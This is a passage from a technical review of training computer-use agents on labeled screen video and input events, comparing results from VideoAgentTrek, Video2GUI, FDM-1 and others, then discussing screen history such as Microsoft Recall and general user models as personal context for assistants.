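Finally, the dataset should record whether each reason came from the person's speech, text on the screen, an answer to a question or a model's guess. A developer could then train on all the reasons to teach an agent to use software, but rely only on the person's own words to teach it what people want.

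## Training a language-based agent on labeled video

Once a video has action labels, most developers write the actions as text and use them to train an existing vision-language model. They usually continue the model's pretraining on trajectories mined from video, then fine-tune it on clean human demonstrations. Standard Intelligence skips the text and trains directly on video and input events. In published tests, the video stage yielded gains of a few percentage points, though it is hard to tell how much of that comes from the videos themselves.

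### What the model reads and what it has to predict

Lu and colleagues store each step as a screenshot, a generated reason, an action type and the action's details. In the renaming example, one step would contain a screenshot of the folder with "notes" highlighted, a few sentences about wanting a new name, the action type "press" and the key F2. A trajectory joins these steps into one long sequence of alternating images and text.

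The model goes through this sequence predicting each token from the ones before it, but only some predictions count. Let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be the tokens, and let $m_i$ be 1 if token $i$ counts and 0 if it doesn't. Training reduces

$$-\sum_i m_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

In the first stage, $m_i$ is 1 for text and 0 for images, so the model uses the screens as input but is not trained to predict them. For the second stage, the team rewrites the clean demonstrations as a chat between a user and an assistant. Only the assistant's messages, which contain the next action, count toward the loss.

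Most of the text the model learns to write in the first stage comes from GPT-5. An explanation of four to eight sentences takes perhaps 100 tokens, while a click with its coordinates takes about 15. By that rough estimate, GPT-5's explanations make up nearly nine-tenths of the text, and the actions inferred from the video make up the rest.

In a frame from the exact moment of a click, the cursor is already on the button. A model trained on such frames can learn to report the cursor's position instead of finding the button, which fails when the agent has to move the cursor itself. Xie and colleagues therefore search backward from the click for a frame in which the cursor is away from the target. They also reject videos in which colored boxes or arrows mark the button, since a model could learn to rely on those marks instead.

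Xiong and colleagues turn their mined data into three training tasks. The model has to locate an element on the screen, choose an action given one screenshot and a task instruction, and predict the actions in a whole trajectory. They simply add the three losses together.

### Why the noisy data comes first

The later stage has more influence on how the finished model behaves, so developers use their most trusted data there. The first stage can then expose the model to many programs, and the second can correct some of the mistakes it learned from wrong labels.

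The clearest evidence that the second stage is needed comes from Xiong and colleagues, who tested a model after training it only on video. It completed 6.0% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on a live phone system, down from 16.4% before the training. It also became worse at locating elements. After fine-tuning on clean data as well, it completed 31.9%, so the mined data was useful as preparation even though it was harmful by itself. Neither they nor Lu and colleagues report a run that mixed the two kinds of data or reversed the order, so mixing might work as well.

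In a test on phones, *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) starts from a model that already located about 95% of elements correctly but completed only 36.6% of tasks. Fine-tuning on checked demonstrations raised completion to 64.1%. Adding a stage of training on a large, weakly supervised collection before the same fine-tuning raised it to 70.8%, though accuracy at locating elements fell slightly. Since the model could already locate elements, the added stage seems to have taught it how actions follow one another. This supports the two-stage order in general, whatever the source of the weakly labeled data.

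### VideoAgentTrek: 17 more tasks out of 361

Lu and colleagues labeled 39,000 videos, which gave them 1.52 million steps and about 26 billion tokens. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that completed only 4.5% of OSWorld tasks, and trained it on one pass through these tokens, along with a small amount of data for locating elements. This took about 60 hours on 32 H100 processors. It would cost about $8,000 at the rate Choi and colleagues paid to train their IDM, roughly $4 per processor-hour. In a second stage, they trained the model on 8 billion tokens of human demonstrations.

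With fine-tuning alone, the agent completed an average of 9.3% of OSWorld-Verified, or about 34 of 361 tasks, when allowed 20 steps per task. With the video stage added, it completed 14.1%, or about 51 tasks. Across three runs of each version, the totals ranged from 33 to 34 without the video stage and from 49 to 53 with it, so the difference is much larger than the variation between runs.

When the limit rose to 50 steps, the video-trained agent completed 57 tasks (15.8%), while the other stayed at about 9.3%. Lu and colleagues conclude that long video trajectories teach an agent to make use of extra steps. That may be right, but they ran the 50-step test only once, and the agent completed just four more tasks than in the best 20-step run.

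The video-trained agent may also use more of a longer limit just because it seldom declares itself finished. On AgentNetBench, which compares an agent's individual steps with human ones, it was better at most actions than the agent trained without the video, but its accuracy on the "terminate" action was 23.7%, compared with 58.8% without the video. None of the 1.5 million mined actions is a "terminate", because tutorials end without one.

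However, accuracy on keyboard shortcuts rose from 48.4% to 56.2%, even though the labeling model misses most key presses. Fine-tuning on logged demonstrations probably kept the missing labels from making the agent worse at shortcuts.

To measure the effect of the amount of video, the team repeated the first stage with half of the video tokens.

| Share of the video used | OSWorld-Verified, 50 steps | AgentNetBench, steps correct |
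|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 64.1% |
| 50% | 13.3% | 68.1% |
| 100% | 15.7% | 69.3% |

The first half of the video added about 15 completed tasks and the second half about nine, but each OSWorld figure comes from a single run.

The baseline may also have been weak. Part of the clean data came from OpenCUA, which has a public dataset of human demonstrations called AgentNet. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* that fine-tuning UI-TARS 7B on AgentNet cut its success rate on OSWorld from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. Evidently, accurately logged demonstrations can still make poor training data. Lu and colleagues started from 9.3%, which is in the same range, and a baseline that low is easier to improve on.

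### Video2GUI: locating elements and completing tasks

Xiong and colleagues used far more data: 12.7 million trajectories and about 200 billion tokens, followed by about 15 billion tokens of cleaner data. For their headline gains, they compare the finished agent with the original model before either stage of training. The effect of the video is the smaller difference between the finished agent and one trained only on the cleaner data. The results for Mimo-VL-7B, a model from Xiaomi, were as follows.

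| Test | Original model | Clean stage only | Video, then clean stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro (locating elements) | 41.2% | 49.3% | 56.9% |
| CAGUI (single steps in Chinese-language apps) | 63.4% | 64.2% | 71.0% |
| AndroidWorld (whole tasks on a phone) | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| OSWorld (whole tasks on a desktop) | not given | 10.4% | 12.3% |

ScreenSpot-Pro tests a model on 1,581 instructions to point to something on a high-resolution screenshot of professional software. The video stage raised the model's score by 7.6 points, about half of the 15.7-point gain that the paper highlights, which combines both training stages. The paper's graph of accuracy against the amount of video has the same problem, because it begins at the original model's 41% and ends at the score after both stages.

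The agent completed about ten more of the 116 phone tasks but only about seven more of the 369 desktop tasks. One likely reason is that the datasets in the clean stage mostly cover phones and websites, so the model had little reliable desktop training to build on. The smaller gain on OSWorld therefore doesn't show that these labels are worse than those from Lu and colleagues, who fine-tuned a different model on more suitable data.

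The team also removed the three exercises one at a time. Without whole trajectories, success on AndroidWorld fell from 31.9% to 24.1%, almost to the level of the clean stage alone. So practice at locating elements doesn't replace whole trajectories, at least for completing tasks. Without that practice, the ScreenSpot-Pro score fell to 49.8%, which also removed nearly the whole gain.

### Watch & Learn: training data and examples in the prompt

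Song and colleagues fine-tuned agents on 53,125 video trajectories, with no later stage of training on clean data. Training on the IDM's labels raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on OSWorld-Verified by 11.1 points and UI-TARS-1.5-7B's by 3.8.

Chrome and the image editor GIMP, which online tutorials cover well, account for 17 of the roughly 40 tasks that Qwen gained. About a quarter of the benchmark's tasks involve several applications, and Qwen went from completing none of these to completing one. At 20 steps, the agent from Lu and colleagues also improved little on them, going from five of 92 to between five and seven. One would expect this pattern from footage that mostly demonstrates one feature of one program.

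Song and colleagues also varied the amount of data. From a starting score of 1.9%, Qwen reached 3.3% after 10,000 trajectories, 4.9% after 25,000 and 13.0% after all of them. Song and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum amount of data before it benefits much. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the first half of the data helped most. Their model also had a clean stage, which may have taught it the basic skills that Qwen had to learn from video alone. Both curves have too few points to reliably predict what ten times as much video would do.

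The same trajectories can help an agent without training it. For each task, a program writes a search query, downloads up to 15 YouTube videos and keeps the three best. The IDM labels them, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a reason for each step, and the results go into the agent's prompt as worked examples. An ablation added the parts one at a time to find out which helps.

| Content of the examples | Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI o3 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
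|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 19.0% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
| Screens only | 18.4% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
| Screens and actions | 20.1% | 23.0% | 44.4% |
| Screens, actions and reasons | 22.0% | 24.3% | 45.5% |

Jedi, a system in which o3 plans and a smaller model locates the elements, improved from 50.6% to 52.8% with the full examples. Screens alone did not help, while actions and reasons each helped every model a little. Each difference is between two and seven tasks, so any one could be due to chance, but all six are in the same direction.

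When the team gave o3 examples from randomly chosen videos, it scored 21.8%, the same as without examples. The improvement therefore depends on a video about the right task, and just showing the model how to format an answer isn't enough.

### CUA-Master: videos as a source of tasks

Yu and colleagues also trained on labeled video trajectories, and they used the videos to build new tasks for an agent to carry out in virtual machines. Their video searches covered more than 650 applications. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 115,000 examples in total, then used reinforcement learning on about 12,000 tasks. The model's score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 54.6% to 80.2%.

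That is by far the largest gain in this group, but it's unclear how much of it came from the videos. The paper doesn't give separate counts for the examples taken from video and those recorded in virtual machines, which total 115,000, and it doesn't report results for a version of the system without videos. A natural comparison would have a language model invent the same number of tasks for the same applications, with everything else unchanged. Matching scores would mean the videos were unnecessary, while lower scores would mean they contributed knowledge of what people do with this software, which may be more valuable than the clicks.

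### Video or distillation?

Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. It works well for computer-use agents even without video. *CUA-Lite* (2026) fine-tunes the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 5,000 samples from successful runs by GPT-5.5, which raises the model's score on desktop tasks from 22.6% to 44.8%. Leaving out GPT-5.5's written reasoning lowers the score by 7.6 points.

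This makes the result from Lu and colleagues hard to interpret. Their first stage added inferred actions, reasons written by GPT-5 and data for locating elements, none of which the baseline had. The total gain at 20 steps was 4.8 points, less than reasoning alone added in *CUA-Lite*. The two kinds of reasoning differ, since GPT-5.5 wrote its own before acting, while GPT-5 explained someone else's actions afterward. But GPT-5's reasons could plausibly account for a large share of the 4.8 points.

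Four further training runs would help to separate the causes.

| First stage | What a comparison with the full version would measure |
|---|---|
| The same videos and actions without generated reasons | The value of the stronger model's text |
| Only the data for locating elements | How much of the gain practice at pointing can produce |
| The same screens with actions from other videos | Whether the demonstrated actions matter, or just familiarity with the screens and the format |
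| An equal number of steps performed by the stronger model itself | Whether footage of people adds anything to ordinary distillation |

Lu and colleagues report none of these. Their runs with less video don't help, because the generated reasons shrink along with it.

Xiong and colleagues tested the model without the exercise in locating elements. But Gemini 3 Pro supplied the actions, positions and reasons for all their data, so every version of their agent learned from a stronger model's labels. Yu and colleagues found that stronger labeling models led to better agents. This fits the distillation explanation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that stronger models make fewer labeling errors.

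The best evidence that the videos themselves help comes from Song and colleagues. They describe their fine-tuning data as screens and actions, with no generated reasons. An IDM trained on automated web actions supplied the labels, so Qwen was not trained on a stronger model's decisions. Their comparison with less accurate labels is also close to the third run in the table. When UI-TARS labeled the same videos, Qwen's score rose only to 5.4%, so at least 7.6 points of the 11.1-point gain depended on more accurate action labels.

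The prompting results support the same conclusion. Claude 4 Sonnet improved slightly when given examples with reasons written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scores well below it on this benchmark. Text from a weaker model is very unlikely to have improved Claude's general skill, so the examples probably helped by providing information about the task from the video.

Overall, a weak model does seem to learn something about operating software from labeled video. The fourth comparison, which matters most to a developer deciding what to pay for, is still missing. A strong agent working in virtual machines already produces trajectories with exact labels, so footage of people is worth labeling only if it offers something those trajectories don't.

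### The gains in proportion

The agent from Lu and colleagues reached a final score of 15.8% in 2025. In the tests in *Video-as-Experience*, Qwen3.5-9B, a general model released in 2026 and only slightly larger, scored 41.2% on OSWorld-Verified. No comparable video stage is reported for it. Replacing the starting model therefore raised the score several times as much as adding 1.5 million steps from video.

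The same holds for larger models. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B scored 54.6%. CUA-Master raised that to 80.2% with mined videos, synthetic tasks and reinforcement learning, but Qwen3.8-27B, the model's general-purpose successor of the same size, scored slightly higher at 81.2%. On WeaveBench, where agents can also use a command line, CUA-Master keeps a large lead over Qwen3.8-27B, with 43.9% compared with 14.1%.

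These comparisons don't show that video is useless to a strong model. The training data for the newer general models isn't fully public and could include screen recordings. Xie and colleagues also improved a more recent model, Qwen3-VL-8B, by training it on about 350,000 samples mined from tutorials. But their four benchmarks test locating elements and choosing single steps, so it isn't clear that the model would finish more tasks. The existing tests on whole tasks mostly use models that could barely operate a computer, which have the most to learn from basic footage.

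### What is known about leading agents

*Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, gives a fairly detailed account of training a strong agent, which scores 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified. A larger version scores 87.6%. The team built about 40,000 tasks whose results a program can check, and ran tens of thousands of virtual computers at once for the model to practice on with reinforcement learning. In some tasks a simulated user holds back necessary information until the agent asks for it.

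The team also collected human demonstrations on personalized desktops, including work in design programs such as Blender. The demonstrations contain error recovery and final checks, which tutorials usually lack. A model later wrote reasons for the actions, and a filter removed any reasons that didn't fit the screen or the action. After each round of training, the team collected new data for tasks the agent still failed.

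*Qwen-CUA* doesn't list mined video among its sources of training data, although its first author, Dunjie Lu, also led VideoAgentTrek and the team had the knowledge and tools to label tutorials at scale. It credits logged demonstrations and practice on tasks whose results can be checked. The underlying Qwen model's pretraining data could still have included screen video.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni is another released model with a partly public recipe. NVIDIA trained it on part of Jung and colleagues' dataset of 93,000 trajectories, all of them synthetic. A single model, Kimi-K2.5, generated the goals and carried out the tasks.

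OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't seem to have said publicly whether they train their agents on screen video with inferred actions. Google researchers worked on Watch & Learn, and Xiaomi's model team worked on Video2GUI, so both companies have at least tried the method.

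## Training directly on video and input events

A model can also learn to predict the next mouse movement or key press from continuous video, many times a second, without putting its actions into words. The main example is FDM-1, which Standard Intelligence announced in February 2026. The company trained it on part of its 11 million hours of screen video, using labels from its own inverse dynamics model (IDM). FDM stands for "forward dynamics model", which usually means a model that predicts the next screen, but FDM-1 predicts the next action.

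Like the agents in the previous section, FDM-1 learns by behavior cloning, but from sequences that interleave video frames with input events. A ten-second recording of someone renaming a file, for example, contains 300 frames. Each key press is one token and each release is another, so typing the 11 characters of "budget-2026" takes 22 tokens. The model generates no written reasoning between actions.

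The company didn't start FDM-1 from a language model. It included about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts in the training data, mainly to prepare the model for later training on instructions. Most actions have no transcript before them, so FDM-1 usually had to learn from only the video and the earlier actions.

### A hundred minutes of video in a million tokens

The video encoder fits about 1 hour 40 minutes of video into a million tokens. At 30 frames per second, that is 180,000 frames at about 5.6 tokens per frame. Standard Intelligence estimates that ordinary vision-language models (VLMs) use a million tokens for one minute of video, or about 556 per frame.

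Screen video is hard to compress at a fixed rate because the amount of new information varies so much. A cursor crossing an empty desktop adds almost none, while scrolling through a contract adds a lot. An encoder that uses the same number of tokens for every frame either wastes them on the desktop or loses words from the contract. Standard Intelligence trained its encoder without labels, by having it predict hidden parts of the recording, and says this avoids the trade-off. In a test of transcribing text from the video, the encoder learned about 100 times faster than a basic image model. However, a basic image model is a weak baseline, and the test doesn't measure how often FDM-1 misreads a small digit in a spreadsheet.

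Screenshot-based agents can act on more than the few seconds of context that the company claims. That limit applies only if they receive 30 images a second, which they don't need. At 556 tokens per image, a million tokens hold about 1,800 screenshots. If the agent takes one every four seconds, roughly the rate of actions in the test recordings from Lu and colleagues, those screenshots cover two hours. The encoder's advantage is that it captures motion between actions, such as how a 3D model turns while the user drags it.

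### Dividing mouse movement into 49 bins

On a 1920 by 1080 screen, the mouse can move up to 1,919 pixels left or right between two frames, so there are 3,839 possible horizontal movements, including zero. Most of the large ones are too rare for a model to learn individually. Standard Intelligence therefore divides the movement along each axis by the width or height of the screen and sorts it into one of 49 bins, which get exponentially wider as the movements get larger.

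Suppose horizontal movement has one bin for no movement and 24 bins for each direction, each reaching 1.37 times as far as the one before. A movement of 3 pixels then has its own bin, while one of 300 pixels shares a bin with everything from about 290 to 397. If the software replays each bin as a value near its middle, a cursor that should move 300 pixels to the right moves 340. The model can then select the bin for about 37 pixels to the left in the next frame and the bin for 3 in the frame after that, so the cursor arrives after three frames, or a tenth of a second. Coarse bins are acceptable because the model can keep correcting the movement, which an agent that outputs a single click position can't do.

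FDM-1 learns to predict the position of the next click along with each mouse movement. A movement of ten pixels to the right could begin a path to many different buttons, so predicting the click trains the model to identify the destination early. The company reports that this helps the model produce accurate paths.

It may also discourage the model from copying its last action. Copying is especially likely at 30 frames per second because a moving mouse usually keeps moving. Yue and colleagues had this problem with *Pixels to Play*, which acts 20 times a second. It scored well on recordings but played poorly until they hid its past actions. FDM-1 does receive its past actions, and Standard Intelligence reports no test for copying.

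### Reacting without delay

FDM-1 has 33 milliseconds per frame, and the company cut the delay between capturing the screen and acting to 11 milliseconds. The short delay makes the agent fast and keeps its working conditions close to those in the training recordings, which contain no such lag. One H100 processor can control 42 virtual machines at once.

An agent that writes a paragraph before each click reacts too slowly for games that continue while the model computes. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) has the model queue several actions to cover the time until its next reply. In most office work, the delay slows the task but doesn't cause it to fail, because software such as a spreadsheet waits for input.

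### Inferred labels against logged ones

Standard Intelligence compared policies trained on its contractors' logged recordings with policies trained on video labeled by its IDM. It ran each version 5,000 times per task at each stage of training. The policies trained on inferred labels did better at hitting targets, manipulating interfaces and remembering symbols. In typing and verbal tasks they also improved, but more slowly than those trained on logged labels. The company attributes the slower improvement to noise from the IDM and may mix the two kinds of data in future.

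This explanation is plausible because typing tolerates less error than pointing. A click can be three pixels off and still hit the button, but one wrong letter makes a file name wrong. A policy that gets each character right 99% of the time types "budget-2026" correctly in only about 90% of attempts.

The comparison doesn't isolate label quality, though. The web video is much more varied than the contractors' recordings, and the contractor curve stops early because training had begun to repeat data. The safest conclusion is that training on plentiful video with some labeling errors can teach pointing better than training on a smaller set of logged recordings.

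### A gear, a bank and a car

In one demonstration, FDM-1 makes a gear in the 3D program Blender by pulling faces outward from a polygon. The company that developed FDM-1 used virtual machines that it can copy mid-task, so it could try a step many times from the same state. Its engineers have said they also gave the model a few worked examples and saved a checkpoint at each step.

This greatly affects what the gear demonstrates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gear takes 12 steps and the model gets each right half the time. A single run would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of success. With ten copies at every step and a person or program to pick a good one, the chance of completing the gear would be almost 99%. The demonstration therefore shows that FDM-1 can produce the right movements, but not how reliably it does so unaided.

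In another, the model finds a bug in a mock banking app by fuzzing, which here means reaching as many different states as possible. Fuzzing suits a model that has learned from people clicking around, because almost any plausible action is useful and nobody has to specify the result. Standard Intelligence calls FDM-1 "uniquely good" at it but does not compare it with another agent.

For the third, an engineer drove a real car with the arrow keys of a web interface. After fine-tuning on under an hour of this data, FDM-1 could steer around a block in San Francisco, though the company doesn't say how often a person had to intervene. Before it had learned much from the new data, it correctly predicted left, right or no key 50% of the time. Random guessing would give 33%, but always choosing "no key" could beat 33% if the driver mostly went straight. A more informative baseline, a model with the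 same video encoder but no training on internet video, started lower and improved more slowly, so the screen recordings probably helped.

All these tests are internal, and FDM-1 has no published score on OSWorld-Verified or any other common benchmark, so it is unknown whether it completes more tasks than a language-based agent. The internal tests may also be short. The company runs over a million attempts an hour on 80,000 virtual machines, which leaves less than five minutes per attempt if all the machines run at once.

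The company, then a team of six, raised $75 million in April 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It plans to scale up the series but doesn't seem to have published a successor yet.

### Predicting the next screen before the next action

The closest later system, Photon-1 from the startup Induction Labs, uses no action labels in pretraining. According to gmagazine, it learned to predict compressed versions of future frames from about 160,000 hours of screen video. The company then fine-tuned it on fewer than 35,000 trajectories to teach it to take actions and follow instructions, and finished with reinforcement learning. When it runs, the model predicts the next screen, then outputs an action to get there.

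Photon-1 scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, but again only on an internal benchmark. Its training video has one frame per second, so it lacks the continuous motion that FDM-1 preserves. Photon-1 is relevant here mainly because it suggests that a model may need far less labeled data if it has already learned how screens change.

### From computer games to robots

Choi and colleagues tested whether training on gameplay prepares a model to control robots. Their model falls between the two routes because it starts from the same small VLM as their IDM but learns timed mouse and keyboard events. They trained one version on 259 hours of logged gameplay and another on the same data plus 1,055 hours labeled by their IDM. They then fine-tuned both versions, and a baseline with no gameplay training, on robot demonstrations.

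| Robot test | No gameplay | Logged gameplay | Logged and inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated arm) | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| LIBERO, long tasks only | 54.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| Meta-World (simulated arm) | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| Picking up a cube (real arm) | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| CANVAS (simulated navigation) | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |

The scores of 96.6% on LIBERO and 83.3% on CANVAS, which the paper's summary reports for one model, come from different versions of it. Adding the inferred labels lowered the LIBERO score and raised the CANVAS score. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects requires precise supervision, while navigation depends more on planning and benefits from variety.

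The evidence for the LIBERO gain is strong, with 500 trials for each of its four groups of tasks. Most of the improvement came from the long tasks. The other gains are less certain. The real arm succeeded in 24 of 30 trials, up from 21. The CANVAS percentages are consistent with 150 runs per version, which would mean the inferred labels added 12 successes, and that could be partly luck.

Inferred labels hurt precise control here but helped FDM-1 with pointing. This may be because Standard Intelligence trained its IDM on about 150 times as many logged hours, though the differences between the robots and a cursor could matter more.

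Choi and colleagues didn't train a version on the same gameplay with the actions shuffled, which would have shown whether the actions themselves caused the improvement or whether any extra video would have helped. They also didn't test the model on office software, so the results support the idea that a model learns something general about control from input events, but not that it can learn to use a spreadsheet from games.

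### Telling the model what to do

Without a stated goal, a policy averages over everything people might want at that point. Earlier actions narrow the possibilities, so a model that continues behavior can infer the goal from them. If a user has just added "2026" to the names of two files in a folder, the likely next action is to do the same to the third. TBPN Digest reports that Standard Intelligence plans a product called "tab" to automate stretches of work, and this kind of continuation would be a natural use.

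But examples are a poor way to express prohibitions. The clerk could delete two suppliers to start the agent off, and the agent might correctly continue down the list. Those two deletions wouldn't show that it must keep any supplier with open orders.

Fine-tuning can also set the model's goal, as it did for the car. This works for a job that someone will repeat thousands of times, but an office worker can't record an hour of examples for every request.

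FDM-1's transcripts may have taught it some connections between words and actions, but Standard Intelligence reports no test of whether it follows written instructions. The evidence that policies of this type can do so comes mainly from games. In the test with three red buttons, for example, a written instruction made the policy much more reliable. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) uses scripts to play games with a known goal, so every training example comes with an accurate instruction. Its policy starts from a pretrained VLM, and 15% of each training batch consists of general questions and text to preserve the VLM's language skills. A model trained from scratch on web video has neither accurate instructions for every example nor pretrained language skills.

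Standard Intelligence could easily use its copied virtual machines to test directly whether an agent follows instructions. The company could open the same "Save changes?" box in 1,000 copies, tell half of the agents to save and half to discard, and count how many in each group click each button. A policy that ignores the instruction would choose each button at about the same rate in both groups.

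Standard Intelligence says in *A Brief Fundraising Update* that current alignment techniques are not enough to steer a model that learns as well as a person. The company also mentions studies of small versions of the problem, but it doesn't seem to have published the results.

### Choosing between the two routes

| | Language-based agent | Model trained on video and input events |
|---|---|---|
| Usual input | Instruction and screenshots | Continuous video and earlier input |
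| Output | A named action, often after a written reason | Small mouse movements and key events |
| Best suited to | Forms, documents, tasks with written conditions | Drawing, 3D modeling, games |
| Evidence | Public benchmarks | Mostly internal tests and demonstrations |

The language-based approach is well ahead for ordinary office work. Scores on *OSWorld 2.0* already contradict Standard Intelligence's argument in February that agents built on VLMs couldn't do long tasks or scale to competence. By September, Furze (2026), in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, considered computer use mostly solved by general models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. These agents still fail most long tasks, so "solved" is too strong, but they can take an instruction and explain what they are about to do. *Qwen-CUA* also has a dedicated action for asking the user for information or confirmation, whereas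 FDM-1 can output only keyboard and mouse input and would have to type its question into some program.

The case for continuous control is stronger in professional desktop software. Nayak and colleagues found that the main bottleneck for the desktop models they tested was locating the right point on the screen. A model that receives the cursor's position 30 times a second can correct a near miss before clicking. However, nobody seems to have run both kinds of agent on the same tasks in such software.

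Developers can also combine the two. *TaskFrame* (2026) connects a planner for whole tasks to a controller that chooses keys and camera movements frame by frame in a game. To align them, it trains the planner to describe the current actions in short phrases. On a desktop, a language model could similarly read the request, check the open orders and ask the manager, leaving only the mouse work to a model like FDM-1.

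## Screen history as personal context for an assistant

Screen recordings can make an AI system more useful in two ways. Developers can train a model on recordings from many people, which changes the model for everyone who uses it. An assistant can also use one person's screen history, the stored record of what has appeared on their screen over days or months. In that case, software searches the history and adds the relevant parts to the model's input, without changing the model itself.

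A model trained on the renaming video learns how people rename files. An assistant that consults the person's screen history can find out that they renamed "notes" to "budget-2026" on Tuesday, just after an email from accounting. One legible screenshot of the email is enough for this, so the assistant doesn't need 30 images a second. The person can also withdraw the information by deleting the screenshot, whereas deleting a video doesn't undo training that has already used it.

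### How Microsoft Recall works

Recall is a Windows feature that takes screenshots while a person works and makes them searchable. It runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a processor for running AI models locally. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 and began the general release in April 2025, after privacy complaints and several delays, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's Recall and improved Windows search start rolling out*.

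According to the 2024 version of Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, Recall takes a snapshot every five seconds if the screen has changed since the last one. That produces at most 5,760 snapshots in an eight-hour day, and two or three during the ten-second renaming. Recall doesn't save audio or continuous video. Text recognition software on the PC extracts the words from the snapshots, according to Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space*.

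The next step is a semantic index. As Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) explains, the index converts text and images into vectors, which are lists of numbers. In indexes of this kind, items with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software usually converts a search query into a vector $q$ too, and ranks each stored vector $v$ by

$$\cos(q, v) = \frac{q \cdot v}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

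which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. A search for "supplier list" can therefore find a snapshot of a page headed "approved vendors". Microsoft's *Retrace your steps with Recall* gives the user a choice between scrolling along a timeline and describing what they remember. Microsoft offers "blue sustainability slide from last meeting" as a sample query.

How far back Recall's history goes depends partly on the computer's storage. By default, Recall can use 25 GB on a computer with 256 GB of storage and 150 GB on one with a terabyte or more. Users can have snapshots deleted after 30, 60, 90 or 180 days. Otherwise Recall deletes the oldest ones when the space runs out. It skips private browsing in supported browsers and any apps or websites the user excludes, and it tries to filter out passwords and card numbers. Because of these gaps, something missing from the history may still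 have happened.

Recall is off until the user opts in, and Microsoft still labeled it a preview in August 2026. A security researcher says he can still extract its contents, though Microsoft doesn't regard his method as exploiting a flaw, according to Clubic's *Windows 11 : l’ultracontroversée Recall de nouveau épinglée par un chercheur en sécurité*.

For now, Recall is mainly a memory aid for the user, not a source of context for an assistant. Microsoft states that it can't view the snapshots and that Recall doesn't share them with third parties. That rules out training on them and keeps them from other companies' assistants. The exception is screenshots that a user attaches to feedback.

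Microsoft is also testing Context Vault, an app that takes no automatic screenshots, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*. Users instead add files, web pages or copied text by hand and can then let an outside assistant such as Claude read them. They know exactly what the assistant can see, but they have to recognize in advance what will matter, and few people would think to save a two-line message about open orders.

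### Lumière, an early attempt

Assistants that infer what a user needs are older than language models. Microsoft began its Lumière project in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes a version for Excel. It used a Bayesian network, a model of how likely each action is under each possible need, to choose among about 40 problems a user might have. Searching through several menus, pausing, or undoing a step raised the probability that the person wanted help. When that probability passed a threshold the user had set, a small window offered advice, and if ignored it disappeared with a brief apology. To prepare the design, the team had experts watch novices' screens from another room and type advice. The experts could often work out the goal, but when they were wrong, users still took the advice seriously and began trying the features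 it mentioned, which the experts mistook for confirmation of their guess. Microsoft built the Office Assistant of 1997 on this research, but left out the lasting profile of each user's skills and the calculation of when to offer help.

### Turning screenshots into statements about a person

Unlike Lumière, which could recognize only the needs its designers had listed, a general user model has no such list. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a collection of written statements about a person, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the statement that the person is invited gets a confidence of 1.0, but the statement that they need to buy or rent a suit gets only 0.4 because the invitation doesn't mention one.

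The software takes screenshots when the person types or clicks. A vision-language model transcribes them and describes the actions, and a filter removes material the person probably wouldn't want recorded. A language model then proposes statements and gives a reason and a confidence level for each.

To compare a new statement with older ones, the software searches for shared words and multiplies each result's relevance by

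$$e^{-2\alpha d}$$

where $d$ is the statement's age in days and $\alpha$ is a score for how quickly it goes out of date. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a statement keeps 82% of its relevance after a day, and with $\alpha = 1$ it keeps 14%. The paper is inconsistent about which statements should get high scores. In one example, being a PhD student gets 1.0 because it lasts, while debugging a memory leak gets 0.6. Under the formula, the system would then forget the PhD faster than the bug.

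A language model next sorts the search results into identical, similar and unrelated statements, and revises them where necessary. In the paper's example, the system first notes, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, that someone looks at ice cream recipes while writing. It then infers, also with a confidence of 6, that they sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised statement, that ice cream recipes regularly distract them, gets a confidence of 10. That is a large jump, since two independent observations that would each raise a probability from 50% to 60% would together raise it to about 69%.

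### How accurate the statements are

The team first tested the method on email. Eighteen people each had the system process their last 200 messages and then judged ten of its statements. They rated 76% as correct, including every one with the highest confidence. A version without retrieval (73%) and one without retrieval or revision (74%) were about as accurate, but people preferred the full system's statements in direct comparisons.

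To check the confidence scores, Shaikh and colleagues calculated the Brier score,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence in statement $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the person judged it correct and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a confidence of 50% for everything would give 0.25. The full system scored 0.17. That sounds good, but giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18.

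For the field test, the team built the model into an assistant called Gumbo, and five people ran it on their own computers for five days. Gumbo only watched for the first 24 hours, then began to make suggestions. Participants judged 79% of the sampled statements correct, but the raw confidence scores had a Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that 50% confidence in every statement would have given. The paper calls the statements calibrated and attributes the error to confidence scores that were too low. Scores that are too low may still rank the statements correctly, and a developer could correct them.

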